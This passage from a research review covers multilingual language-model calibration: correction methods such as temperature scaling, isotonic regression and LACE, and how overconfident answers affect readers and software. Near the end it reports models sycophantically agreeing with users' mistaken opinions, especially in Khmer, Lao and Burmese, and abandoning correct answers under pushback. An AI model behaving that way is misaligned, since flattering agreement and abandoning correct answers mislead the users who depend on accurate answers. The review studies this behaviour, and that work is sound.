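Llama's score may have dropped in English because it understood the English articles well enough to follow their false details. The prompt told Llama to base its verdict on the documents, and the study did not record what it would have answered without them, so the drop is not clear evidence that Llama lacks robustness in English, its strongest language. The results after translation support the comprehension explanation. Translating the claims into English raised Llama's score with undamaged articles from 18% to 51% for Romanian and from 25% to 64% for Greek, so poor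 comprehension probably lowered its original scores in those languages.

### Correct facts that models fail to use

A model can also give a wrong answer after reading good evidence because it can't fit the evidence into its reasoning. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TRACK, a set of 1,500 English problems. In a typical problem, the model must work out where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. The model first answers a separate question about each fact the problem requires. It then gets the correct version of every fact it didn't know and tries the whole problem again.

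The table shows how often the final answer was right without these facts and with them added to the prompt.

| Model | Wikipedia questions | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 33% → 34% | 29% → 27% | 40% → 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17% → 91% | 24% → 26% | 59% → 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% → 92% | 40% → 41% | 85% → 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% → 94% | 48% → 49% | 94% → 99% |

On the Wikipedia questions, a small Qwen model gained 74 points from the facts, while a Llama model more than six times its size gained one. Llama got only a third of these questions right on its own, so superior knowledge can't explain its small gain. It more likely failed to use the added facts. In CLEAR, such a failure would appear as a low persuasion rate, which a reader could easily mistake for stubbornness.

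Feng and colleagues emphasise that correct facts can make performance worse. When they simply added the facts to the prompt, answer accuracy fell by amounts small enough to be chance. It fell more with other methods, such as one that splits the question into parts and looks up each fact separately, which lowered Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 33% to 22%.

Irrelevant material made the task harder for some models. Qwen3-1.7B solved 84% of Wikipedia questions with both a right answer and faithful reasoning when the prompt contained the missing facts for one question, but only 22% when it contained the facts for 500. GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 71%. A small model given many search results could therefore look resistant to evidence when it can't find the relevant sentence.

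Mistakes also spread through the reasoning. Feng and colleagues looked for the first required fact that each chain of reasoning omitted or contradicted. These first failures made up 8% to 15% of all facts, depending on the type of problem, and facts that went missing after an earlier failure made up another 8% to 32%. Even when every fact was present, the conclusion could be wrong. With added facts and longer reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required programming functions correctly in 77% of cases but produced a fully correct solution in only 41%.

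TRACK measures "knowledge confidence" as the share of ten answers to a question about a single fact that are correct. Most facts scored close to either 100% or zero, and Feng and colleagues infer that models either know a fact or are aware that they don't. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores zero, although the agreement method would put its confidence at 100%. The results therefore show that the models were consistently right or consistently wrong about most facts, but not whether they had any doubt about their wrong answers.

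TRACK does not cover other languages, but language differences seem to make combining facts harder even when the facts don't conflict. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B English questions that required facts from several documents. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. On questions that needed two documents, the model scored 56 when all the documents were in English and 51 when at least one was in another language. On questions that needed four, it scored 41 and 31, so mixing languages lowered the score more when questions required more steps.

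Meng and colleagues also split two-step questions into their parts. For up to 18% of the questions the model got wrong, it answered both parts correctly when they were asked separately. A test of whether the model understands a document can therefore miss a failure to combine that document with other information.

### Which explanation each result supports

The table matches the main results to the explanation that fits best and the alternative that is hardest to exclude.

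| Result | Best explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Kept answers were right more often in English than in Swahili (CLEAR) | Better knowledge in English | Unusable replies in Swahili |
| Qwen3-80B kept more wrong answers in English than in Swahili (CLEAR) | Inflated confidence in English | Too little weight on English documents |
| Aya kept right and wrong Swahili answers about equally (CLEAR) | Misunderstood evidence | Unusable replies |
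| Models sided with the document in the question's language | Preference for that language | Knowledge, which Ki and colleagues largely ruled out |
| Qwen 2.5 gave up right answers most often in English | Deference to the user | Low confidence in those answers |
| Llama followed altered English articles | Obedience to the prompt | Weak knowledge of the claims |
| Llama 3.2 gained little from correct facts (TRACK) | Failure to use evidence | Resistance to the new facts |

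CLEAR raised the question of whether models keep their answers in English because of better knowledge or overconfidence. The evidence for better knowledge is stronger. That explanation fits the average across six models, and the answers each model kept were more accurate in English. The evidence for overconfidence in English comes mainly from Qwen3-80B, which was reluctant to change both right and wrong answers.

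## How to correct confidence in each language

A developer can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model, usually by comparing its confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers and then adjusting later confidence scores to match. The simplest corrections need only the confidence scores and some of these questions in each language, while others need access to the model's internal calculations. Developers who train their own models can also reduce overconfidence during training, for example with label smoothing, which Huang and colleagues tested.

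### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling raises or lowers all of a model's confidence figures with a single number, the temperature *T*. A model computes a raw score *z* for each option before it turns the scores into probabilities. The developer divides every score by *T* first:

probability of option *i* = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ sum over all options *j* of e^(zⱼ/T).

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. On a yes/no question, a temperature of *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. If a model gives its answer a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root, which makes the odds 3 to 1 and the confidence 75%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

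To choose *T*, the developer tries many values on labelled questions and keeps the one that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. This takes a fraction of a second, according to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method.

Temperature scaling works poorly when a model is usually wrong. If the developer applies it to a stated confidence of 90%, even a very high temperature only moves the figure towards 50%. If just 20% of the answers are right, at least 30 points of overconfidence remain. Platt scaling avoids this by also adding a constant:

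corrected log-odds = *a* × log-odds + *b*.

The constant *b* in Platt scaling can push confidence below 50%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares temperature scaling and Platt scaling on confidence stated by Llama-3.2-3B. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 57% to 30%, while Platt scaling reduced it to 1%. Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice for stated confidence or P(True) in low-resource languages, where accuracy is often below 50%.

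#### Why one temperature fails for all languages

Suppose a model is overconfident in language A and underconfident in language B, and the developer fits one temperature to equal numbers of yes/no questions in both.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 90% |
| Confidence before | 90% | 75% |
| Temperature that would correct it | 2 | 0.5 |
| Confidence at the best shared temperature, 1.28 | 85% | 70% |

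The shared temperature reduces the error in A from 15 points to 10 but increases it in B from 15 to 20, so the average is no better.

Zhou and colleagues found much the same when they fitted a single temperature across 15 languages on MMMLU. Aya was overconfident in all of them, and the shared temperature lowered its ECE from 24.4% to 15.4%. LLaMA3 was close to calibrated in some languages and up to 19 points underconfident in others, and its ECE rose from 22.4% to 23.4%.

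A shared temperature can work if the model is miscalibrated in the same direction in most languages. Yang and colleagues tested this on mBERT, which they had trained to answer questions in English. Fitting the temperature on 10,600 English questions cut average ECE over 12 languages from 16.4% to 6.3%, and fitting it on 3,000 questions in seven languages cut it to 5.9%. The multilingual temperature also helped in languages missing from the fitting set, such as Swahili and Korean. But it raised ECE in English from 6.8% to 7.9%, so a separate temperature for each language is safer where labelled questions exist.

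### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a table that converts each confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level. The only rule is that a higher original confidence never gets a lower corrected one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the method learns the boundaries between confidence groups from the data instead of fixing them in advance. The invented example below has 400 labelled answers.

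| Confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 70% | 100 | 55 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 52.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |

Answers given with 80% confidence were right less often than those given with 70%, so the method merges the two groups and assigns their combined accuracy to both.

The flexibility of isotonic regression is useful for multi-step problems. If all ten sampled reasoning chains agree, the confidence is 100%, and no temperature can lower it because the odds are infinite. Isotonic regression replaces the 100% with the share of such answers that were right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on maths questions, because it can correct errors that vary with the confidence level.

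This method also works when only the model's answers are visible. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence in 19 of 21 combinations of model and test.

This method needs more data than temperature scaling, and merging groups loses information. The answers at 70% and 80% now tie, which can lower AUROC, the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sharing one table between languages also has the same problem as sharing one temperature. With a shared table, ECE on MMMLU fell to 9.2% for Aya but only to 20.2% for LLaMA3.

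### Reading confidence from inner layers

A model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA3). Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that represents the text so far. Normally the model converts only the last layer's hidden state into token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same conversion to every earlier layer and recorded the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer.

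In English, LLaMA3's ECE fell steadily through to the last layer. In most other languages, it was lowest at some layer from 24 onwards and then rose again. In German, it was more than 13 points lower at layer 29 than at the last layer, and in Hindi it was more than 16 points lower.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the inner layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and that training mostly on English then shapes the last layer. The pattern fits this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the training. A simpler cause may contribute, since LLaMA3's last layer seems to give some probability to tokens other than the four option letters. Before using inner layers, a developer should rescale the four probabilities to add up to one and measure how much of the error remains.

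#### The LACE method

Zhou and colleagues use these layers in a method called LACE, short for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble. For each language, the developer takes the following steps:

1. Ask the model labelled questions and record its final answers.
2. Convert the hidden state at every layer into probabilities and note the probability of the final answer.
3. Calculate the ECE of each layer and keep the layers with a lower ECE than the last one.
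4. For each new question, average the probabilities from the layers kept for that language.
5. Rescale the average with a temperature or an isotonic table fitted for that language.

The table shows the results on MMMLU, averaged over languages.

| Method | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 64% | 24.4% | 68% |
| Last layer, shared isotonic table | 20.2% | 63% | 9.2% | 68% |
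| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3% | 71% | 17.6% | 67% |
| LACE without step 5 | 6.0% | 73% | 11.4% | 68% |
| LACE with temperature scaling | 4.3% | 73% | 4.9% | 68% |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1% | 69% | 3.5% | 67% |

The comparison favours LACE because LACE gets a separate correction for each language, while the last layer gets a shared one. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for the last layer with separate corrections, a setup that is easier than LACE and worth trying first. AUROC is better evidence of whether the layers themselves help, because rescaling confidence within a language can lower AUROC, as isotonic regression did for LLaMA3, but does little to raise it. LACE raised AUROC by 9 points for LLaMA3 but did not raise it for Aya.

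LACE adds almost no computing time, but it needs the model's hidden states and labelled questions in every language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 questions per language. The layers chosen with 500 overlapped by 88% with those chosen with 1,000, but the overlap fell to 51% with 100. The questions should also resemble the ones users will ask. Layers chosen on Belebele, a reading test, lowered LLaMA3's MMMLU error only to 15.6%.

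The gains were smaller on multi-step maths. On MGSM, LACE cut LLaMA3's average ECE from 35.5% to 19.1%, but its ECE in English rose from 14.8% to 18.1%. Zhou and colleagues had only 100 problems per language to both choose and test layers, so some layers may have looked better by luck. A developer can limit this risk by keeping the last layer unless inner layers also do better on a second set of questions.

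#### Low error without discrimination

The most striking difference between layers on MGSM was in Bengali, where LLaMA3 solved 18% of the problems. When confidence was measured as the margin between the two most likely tokens, ECE was 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. The low ECE doesn't show that confidence at layer 23 distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, because a layer that gave every answer a confidence of 18% would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance.

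An ECE of 1.6% is low enough to suggest that something like this happened. With only 100 answers, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of about 3 points by chance, and more if its confidence varied between answers, as good discrimination requires. Zhou and colleagues also picked the best layer on the same 100 problems they scored it on, which makes a lucky result more likely. They released each layer's AUROC with their code, so developers can check these values before using layer 23.

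On MMMLU, by contrast, the rise in LLaMA3's AUROC shows that LACE did more than lower every confidence figure to match poor accuracy.

### A probe trained in one language

A developer may have no labelled questions in a language at all. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, published in May, tested whether a correction learned in one language works in others. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from the hidden state whether an answer is right:

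confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(v·h + b)).

Here *h* is a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, *v* is a list of learned weights that multiply the numbers in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe was trained on French questions and applied unchanged to five other languages. The table compares this probe with ones trained on each language, using Qwen3-8B's short answers to factual questions from MKQA.

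| Language | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 83% | 20% | 11% |
| Russian | 80% | 79% | 16% | 11% |
| Polish | 73% | 82% | 24% | 11% |
| English | 70% | 78% | 22% | 13% |
| Japanese | 64% | 87% | 16% | 7% |

The French probe separated right answers from wrong ones in Spanish and Russian about as well as probes trained on those languages, but it did much worse in Japanese. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed layers from the probe, the middle layers mattered most, which supports the idea that languages share some information about whether an answer is right.

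Calibration was worse with the French probe in all five languages. Kyriakou and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in accuracy, since a probe trained on French, where 18% of answers are right, will predict a similar share elsewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, because ECE rose most in Polish, where accuracy was 16%, close to the French figure.

ECE alone would again be misleading. A baseline that used only the model's accuracy on the training questions had an average ECE of 4%, lower than that of any probe in the table, but its AUROC was 50%, no better than chance.

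If some labelled questions are available, the average token probability may be a better starting point than the probe. In Japanese, it had an AUROC of 81% and an ECE of 56%, compared with 64% and 16% for the French probe. Rescaling can correct the ECE but not the AUROC, so a developer with labelled Japanese questions should start from the token probabilities.

The probe needs access to hidden states. Kyriakou and colleagues tested it only on 8-billion-parameter models that gave short answers, in six languages, none of them low-resource. They expect worse results in languages less related to the training language. It is therefore unknown whether a probe trained in French or English would work for Yoruba, or at the end of a long reasoning chain.

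### Choosing the language of the prompt

Having a model reason in English can improve its uncertainty estimates, but the developer must also decide whether to give it the question in the user's language, in English or in both. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, September 2026) compared these options for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B on Belebele and on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of exam questions with ten answer choices.

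The table shows Qwen's accuracy, followed in brackets by the signed gap, which is the published mean confidence minus accuracy.

| Test | Languages | User's language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 66% (−3) | 87% (+1) | 80% (+7) |
| Reading | Urdu, Yoruba | 46% (0) | 85% (+1) | 82% (−3) |
| Exam | Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 33% (+8) | 35% (+9) | 46% (+9) |
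| Exam | Urdu, Yoruba | 29% (+10) | 36% (+8) | 45% (+11) |

The first row shows most clearly how a bilingual prompt can cause overconfidence. With English alone, Qwen's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Adding the original text lowered accuracy by 7 points but confidence by only 1.

On exam questions, the bilingual prompt raised accuracy and confidence by similar amounts, so the signed gap between them hardly changed. But confidence matched accuracy less closely at individual confidence levels. In Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili, ECE rose from 13.8% with the user's language alone to 21.5% with the bilingual prompt. In Urdu and Yoruba, it rose from 12.8% to 17.6%.

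The effect depends on the model. On the same exam questions, the bilingual prompt left LLaMA underconfident by 4 to 5 points. LLaMA's English results are odd. Its accuracy on the reading test was 82% when English replaced high-resource languages but 44% when English replaced Urdu and Yoruba, although the same questions in English should be about equally hard whichever language they replace. The prompt still required answers in the user's language, which may have caused the difference.

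#### Switching prompts automatically

Mitra and Agrawal's method, Reliability-Aware Adaptive Inference (RAAI), adds English only when it seems likely to help. It has two separate parts:

- **RouteGate** first asks the question in the user's language. It switches to the bilingual prompt if the last layer's confidence is low, or if the best-calibrated inner layers confidently favour another answer.
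- **SeqGate** looks for groups of languages in which the model is often wrong, badly calibrated and sure of its answers. For these, it has the model reason in the user's language, then in English, and then reconcile the two.

SeqGate produced the larger gains in accuracy. Mitra and Agrawal report that it raised Qwen's accuracy on exam questions in Urdu and Yoruba from 29% to 51%. Compared with using the user's language alone, RouteGate lowered ECE in 10 of 12 combinations of model, test and language group.

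Some of the published ECE figures can't be correct, however. For LLaMA on exam questions in Urdu and Yoruba, RouteGate's reported ECE is 4.0%, although mean confidence was 37.6% and accuracy was 28.6%. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 9 points here, so the improvement in calibration in this case is unconfirmed.

A fixed English prompt sometimes worked better than either part of RAAI. On reading questions in Urdu and Yoruba, Qwen had an accuracy of 85% and an ECE of 6.5% with the English prompt, compared with 71% and 13.2% with RouteGate and 84% and 8.4% with SeqGate. RAAI also requires translating the question and uses up to 2.4 times as much computation. It makes sense to compare the three fixed prompts in each language before building a system that switches between them.

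### Choosing a method

The choice of correction method depends mainly on the developer's access to the model and the number of labelled questions in each language. The numbers below are rough guides.

| Access to the model | Labelled questions per language | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A few hundred | Platt scaling of stated confidence |
| Answers only | 1,000 or more | Isotonic regression on stated confidence or agreement |
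| Token probabilities | A few hundred | Temperature scaling for multiple-choice answers, Platt scaling for P(True) |
| Hidden states | 500 or more | The methods above, then LACE if the error remains large |
| Hidden states | None | A probe trained in a related language |

If labelled questions are scarce, the developer can translate an English set and ask speakers of the language to check it. For multi-step problems, the correction should apply to agreement among complete reasoning chains or to P(True), not to the probability of the option letter. A correction fitted on trivia questions may fail on maths problems.

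Before using a correction, the developer should calculate ECE and AUROC with and without it on new labelled questions in each language. Platt scaling with a positive *a* and temperature scaling on yes/no questions both leave AUROC unchanged. A large fall in AUROC after isotonic regression suggests that the regression merged too many groups. Changing the layer, probe or prompt can move AUROC in either direction. With 250 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a small fall may be due to chance.

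If AUROC was close to 50% to begin with, none of the rescaling methods will make the confidence useful. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman et al., 2026) found a similar limit when using small models' low confidence to identify mistakes that a larger model would correct. Across English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, AUROC for this task averaged 71% on topic classification and 61% on reading, but only 51% on the exam questions in MMLU-ProX-Lite. For the exam questions, using confidence to choose which answers to pass to the larger model was hardly better than choosing at random.

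## What miscalibration does to people who rely on the answers

Miscalibration affects people through the wording of an answer and through software that acts on the confidence figure. A chatbot might write "I am sure it is Paris" and leave the reader to decide how much to trust it. A customer service system might send an answer automatically when confidence is above 90% and otherwise pass the question to an employee. The harm therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and on how people and software respond to its confidence.

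### How models word their certainty

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured models' errors and readers' responses separately. They gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten worked examples, half phrased confidently and half doubtfully.

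Three annotators per language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak ("it could be"), moderate ("it is likely") and strong ("it is definitely"). The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels to sort Llama's phrases.

GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The larger Llama model was wrong in 39% of its strongly worded answers, and the smaller one in 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the Llama models' accuracy did not differ significantly with wording.

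GPT-4o also used strong wording more often in some languages than in others, broadly matching the habits of each language's speakers. The last column below is the product of the other two and does not appear in the paper.

| Language | Strongly worded answers | Of these, wrong | Strongly worded and wrong, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42% | 11% | 5% |
| German | 53% | 15% | 8% |
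| Mandarin | 80% | 18% | 14% |

A Mandarin reader would see a strongly worded mistake about three times as often as an English reader. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases were weak, so at most 6% of answers were strongly worded mistakes.

These comparisons between languages are rough because GPT-4o often left out the phrase it was supposed to add. It included one in 89% of its French answers, 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin answers. Rathi and colleagues excluded the answers without one, so each language's figures come from a different set of questions.

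### How readers respond to the wording

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. Each question came with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer itself. Participants chose between using the AI's answer and looking the answer up later.

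The table combines their choices with GPT-4o's errors. The last row is the chance that a reader uses a strongly worded answer and the answer is wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that readers used | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Used and wrong | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

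The risk was 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. GPT-4o's errors contributed more to this difference (a factor of 1.32) than readers' greater reliance on the answers did (a factor of 1.19). In German, the model's errors raised the risk by 37% compared with English, while readers' caution lowered it by 7%.

The French column is misleading because the English figure for reliance is an average over all three groups. French speakers relied on phrases about equally in French and English, so the 12-point difference probably comes mostly from who took part. The Japanese result is firmer, because the same people relied more on phrases of every strength in Japanese than in English, including "I think".

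Multiplying the two rates assumes that readers rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That was reasonable when they couldn't see the answer, but in ordinary use an absurd answer might make them suspicious. The errors also came from exam questions, while the readers' choices came from geography questions. The last row covers only strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese than in German. The row therefore doesn't show which readers would accept the most mistakes overall.

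People who read a phrase as less certain may not rely on it less. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese readers rated high-certainty phrases as less certain than other readers did, whereas Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers relied on such phrases more. The studies had different participants, and the first asked how sure the AI seemed while the second asked what the reader would do. A developer who adjusts phrases until readers interpret them correctly still has to check whether readers act on that interpretation.

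The phrases also predicted accuracy poorly. On open questions, Terranova and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 49% for the confidence readers would infer from the models' wording.

### Wrong advice can make people more confident

A wrong answer can also change how sure people are of themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the AI model almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

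One experiment with 812 people recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The results below are for participants who had no money at stake.

| | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% |
| Mean confidence | 30 | 76 |

If the scale is read as a percentage, people without the AI were almost calibrated on average, with a gap of 2 points, while those with access to it were overconfident by 66 points. People who could have answered correctly on their own must sometimes have followed the AI's wrong advice, so it didn't just fill gaps in their knowledge.

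Paying participants 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one helped a little. People with access to the AI asked for its advice less often and got 17% right, but their confidence stayed at 74. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much like summaries in search results, and the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

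The advice was wrong by design, so these results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI misleads them in daily life. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't vary how confident the AI sounded. They recruited mainly in the United States and tested only one language.

AI advice can lower people's confidence. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment in which 440 people became less confident when a recommendation labelled as AI contradicted their own judgement. Confidence fell most among those who rejected the advice. An AI answer may reassure people who had no firm view and unsettle people who did, which could explain why advice raises confidence in some cases and lowers it in others.

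#### Evidence outside English

No one appears to have run a comparable experiment on how Swahili or Yoruba speakers act on a model's confidence. The studies by Terranova et al. and Rathi et al. covered only languages with a lot of available text, whose speakers are easier to recruit online.

Many people also use AI in a language other than their first. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people check whether they are talking to an AI, found in a survey that most participants whose primary language was Hindi reported using AI in English, while Spanish speakers mostly reported using Spanish. A model's calibration in English therefore matters to many Hindi speakers, but those who can't read English depend on its calibration in Hindi.

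Research on machine translation suggests how people act when they can't check an answer. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) compared people who could read both languages with people who could read only one. The second group relied too much on faulty translations because they didn't know how to judge them or what else to do, not because they were confident in them. A well-calibrated warning would be of limited use to such people unless it came with another option, such as a human translator.

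### Software that acts on confidence

A program that accepts or refuses answers needs a threshold. If a wrong answer costs *L* and a human check costs *c*, accepting an answer with probability *p* of being right is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

If a check costs $1 and a mistake costs $10, the program should accept an answer without a check when the model's confidence is above 90%. This threshold is right for every language in which the confidence is calibrated. But suppose Tamil answers given with 92% confidence are right only 85% of the time. Accepting one then costs $1.50 on average, which is more than the $1 check.

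#### One threshold in two languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* measured this problem in its 25 decision models, whose probabilities other software acts on. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest probability threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. On average, these thresholds accepted 85% of English answers. The same thresholds accepted 80% of Tamil answers, and only 90% of those were right.

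The table shows these averages as approximate counts per 10,000 questions. The assumed overall accuracy is 89% in English, near the middle of the models' range, and 81% in Tamil, consistent with the average loss of 7.8 points.

| | English | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 8,500 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 425 | 800 | 300 |
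| Right answers refused | 825 | 900 | 2,400 |

Tamil speakers get almost twice as many wrong answers as English speakers under the shared threshold, even though the system refuses more of their questions. Raising the Tamil threshold until 95% of the accepted answers are correct removes 500 of those mistakes, but the system then withholds another 1,500 correct answers, which users don't get unless someone checks them.

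Adjusting the threshold can't remove this problem, because the models were less accurate in Tamil than in English and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. AUROC, which measures that separation, was 89.5% in English and 85.3% in Tamil on the same questions.

The loss was smaller in most other languages. At the English threshold, 93.6% of accepted answers were right in German and 90.6% in Swahili. But averages over many tasks hide some severe failures. When the models judged whether text was harmful, their overconfidence was 11.6 points higher in Swahili than in English, and on one test of toxic language their accuracy was 37 points lower. A moderation filter with an English threshold could therefore fail in Swahili without its operator noticing.

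#### Which questions get the larger model

Hossen and colleagues tested passing low-confidence questions from a small model to a larger one and compared how often questions in each language were passed on. In one version, they pooled the questions from four languages and passed on the half with the lowest confidence. In another, they passed on half of the questions in each language.

| Language | Sent to the larger model from the pool | Accuracy with pooling | Accuracy with equal shares |
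|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Bengali | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |

On average, pooling hurt English speakers. The small models were more confident in English, so the system gave English questions less help, and some of the answers to them were wrong. Speakers of the other three languages gained slightly from pooling, although their final accuracy was still 9 to 13 points below English.

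Bengali questions got the least help in three of the nine combinations of model family and test, and Urdu questions in one. In the most unequal case, the share of questions sent on differed by 30 percentage points between languages. Sending on the same share of questions from each language changed overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it did not close the accuracy gap between languages.

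On the exam questions, in every language, the small models were wrong between 63% and 86% of the time even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence. A system that showed users only those answers would have shown them mostly mistakes.

The two studies therefore find different effects. Speakers of low-resource languages receive more wrong answers when the threshold is fixed, but lower confidence in their languages can bring them more help when the budget for the larger model is fixed instead.

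### When a user corrects the model

Miscalibration also affects how a model responds when users object to an answer or supply a document. A model with too much confidence in its answer ignores valid corrections, while one with too little accepts false ones.

To compare the two on yes/no questions, let *p* again be the model's accuracy, *r* the source's reliability and *y* the share of contradicted answers that the model changes. If the model gives up right and wrong answers equally readily, then

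change in accuracy = *y* × (*r* − *p*).

The invented example below compares a model's accuracy before the user supplies the source, which is 70%, with its accuracy afterward.

| | Source is right 90% of the time | Source is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model, changes 10% of contradicted answers | 72% | 68% |
| Yielding model, changes 90% of contradicted answers | 88% | 52% |

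When a model usually yields to documents that contradict it, its accuracy depends largely on theirs, so the same behaviour can help users in one language and harm them in another. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in English and 55% in Swahili, it changes 90% of contradicted answers, and users' documents are right 70% of the time in both languages. Accuracy then falls by 9 points in English and rises by 13.5 points in Swahili. Real models are somewhat selective, and in CLEAR they kept right answers more often than wrong ones in both languages, so documents are more helpful than this calculation implies.

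A user who objects without a document gives the model much less to go on, and the phrasing matters more than it should. Pokharel and Agrawal found that, averaged over six languages, GPT-5.4 mini gave up 39% of its right answers to questions about misconceptions when the user wrote, "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." It gave up only 13% when the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), which examines how models respond when users question them, also found that one phrasing cut Claude's correction rate to 13%.

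Users with mistaken opinions may get more agreement in languages that models barely cover. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a ready-made reply that agreed with the user's opinion or to one that disagreed or refused. The models favored the agreeing reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often in five barely covered languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones.

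A model that didn't understand the text might choose between the replies almost at random, which could raise a low rate of agreement towards 50%. Near-random choice can't fully explain the results, because several models agreed more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics. The test used opinions and fixed replies, so it doesn't show how often a model would accept a false factual correction in Khmer.

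### Checks for users and deployers

Users can check an answer without access to the model's probabilities:

- Before reading the answer, write down your own or note that you don't have one. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but their participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" once an AI answer was available.
- Don't treat a lack of doubtful wording as a sign of accuracy. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, and that models rarely express doubt unless someone asks them to.
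- Ask important questions again in a new conversation. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, in English. Most answers were reliable, but some changed from day to day. A repeated answer can still be wrong.
- Question an answer without declaring it wrong. In the experiments by Pokharel and Agrawal, the mild "Are you sure?" led all three models to abandon fewer right answers than any other objection.
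- Open a cited source and check its date and the place it applies to. Full Fact found outdated facts, and rules for one part of the UK that chatbots presented as applying everywhere. Users of some languages have less to check. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, counted an average of 17.5 sources per ChatGPT answer in English and 4.3 in Twi. A third of the Twi answers had none, whereas the search tool Perplexity gave about as many sources in every language tested.

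People who deploy a model can run larger tests:

- Set the threshold with labelled questions in each language. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, 50 questions per language brought the accuracy of accepted answers to 93.7%, 200 to 94.7% and 500 to 94.9%, against a target of 95%.
- Compare models in the languages that users speak, on questions that people wrote or translated. Two decision models from the same developer lost 15.0 and 3.0 points of accuracy in Tamil because they used different underlying models.
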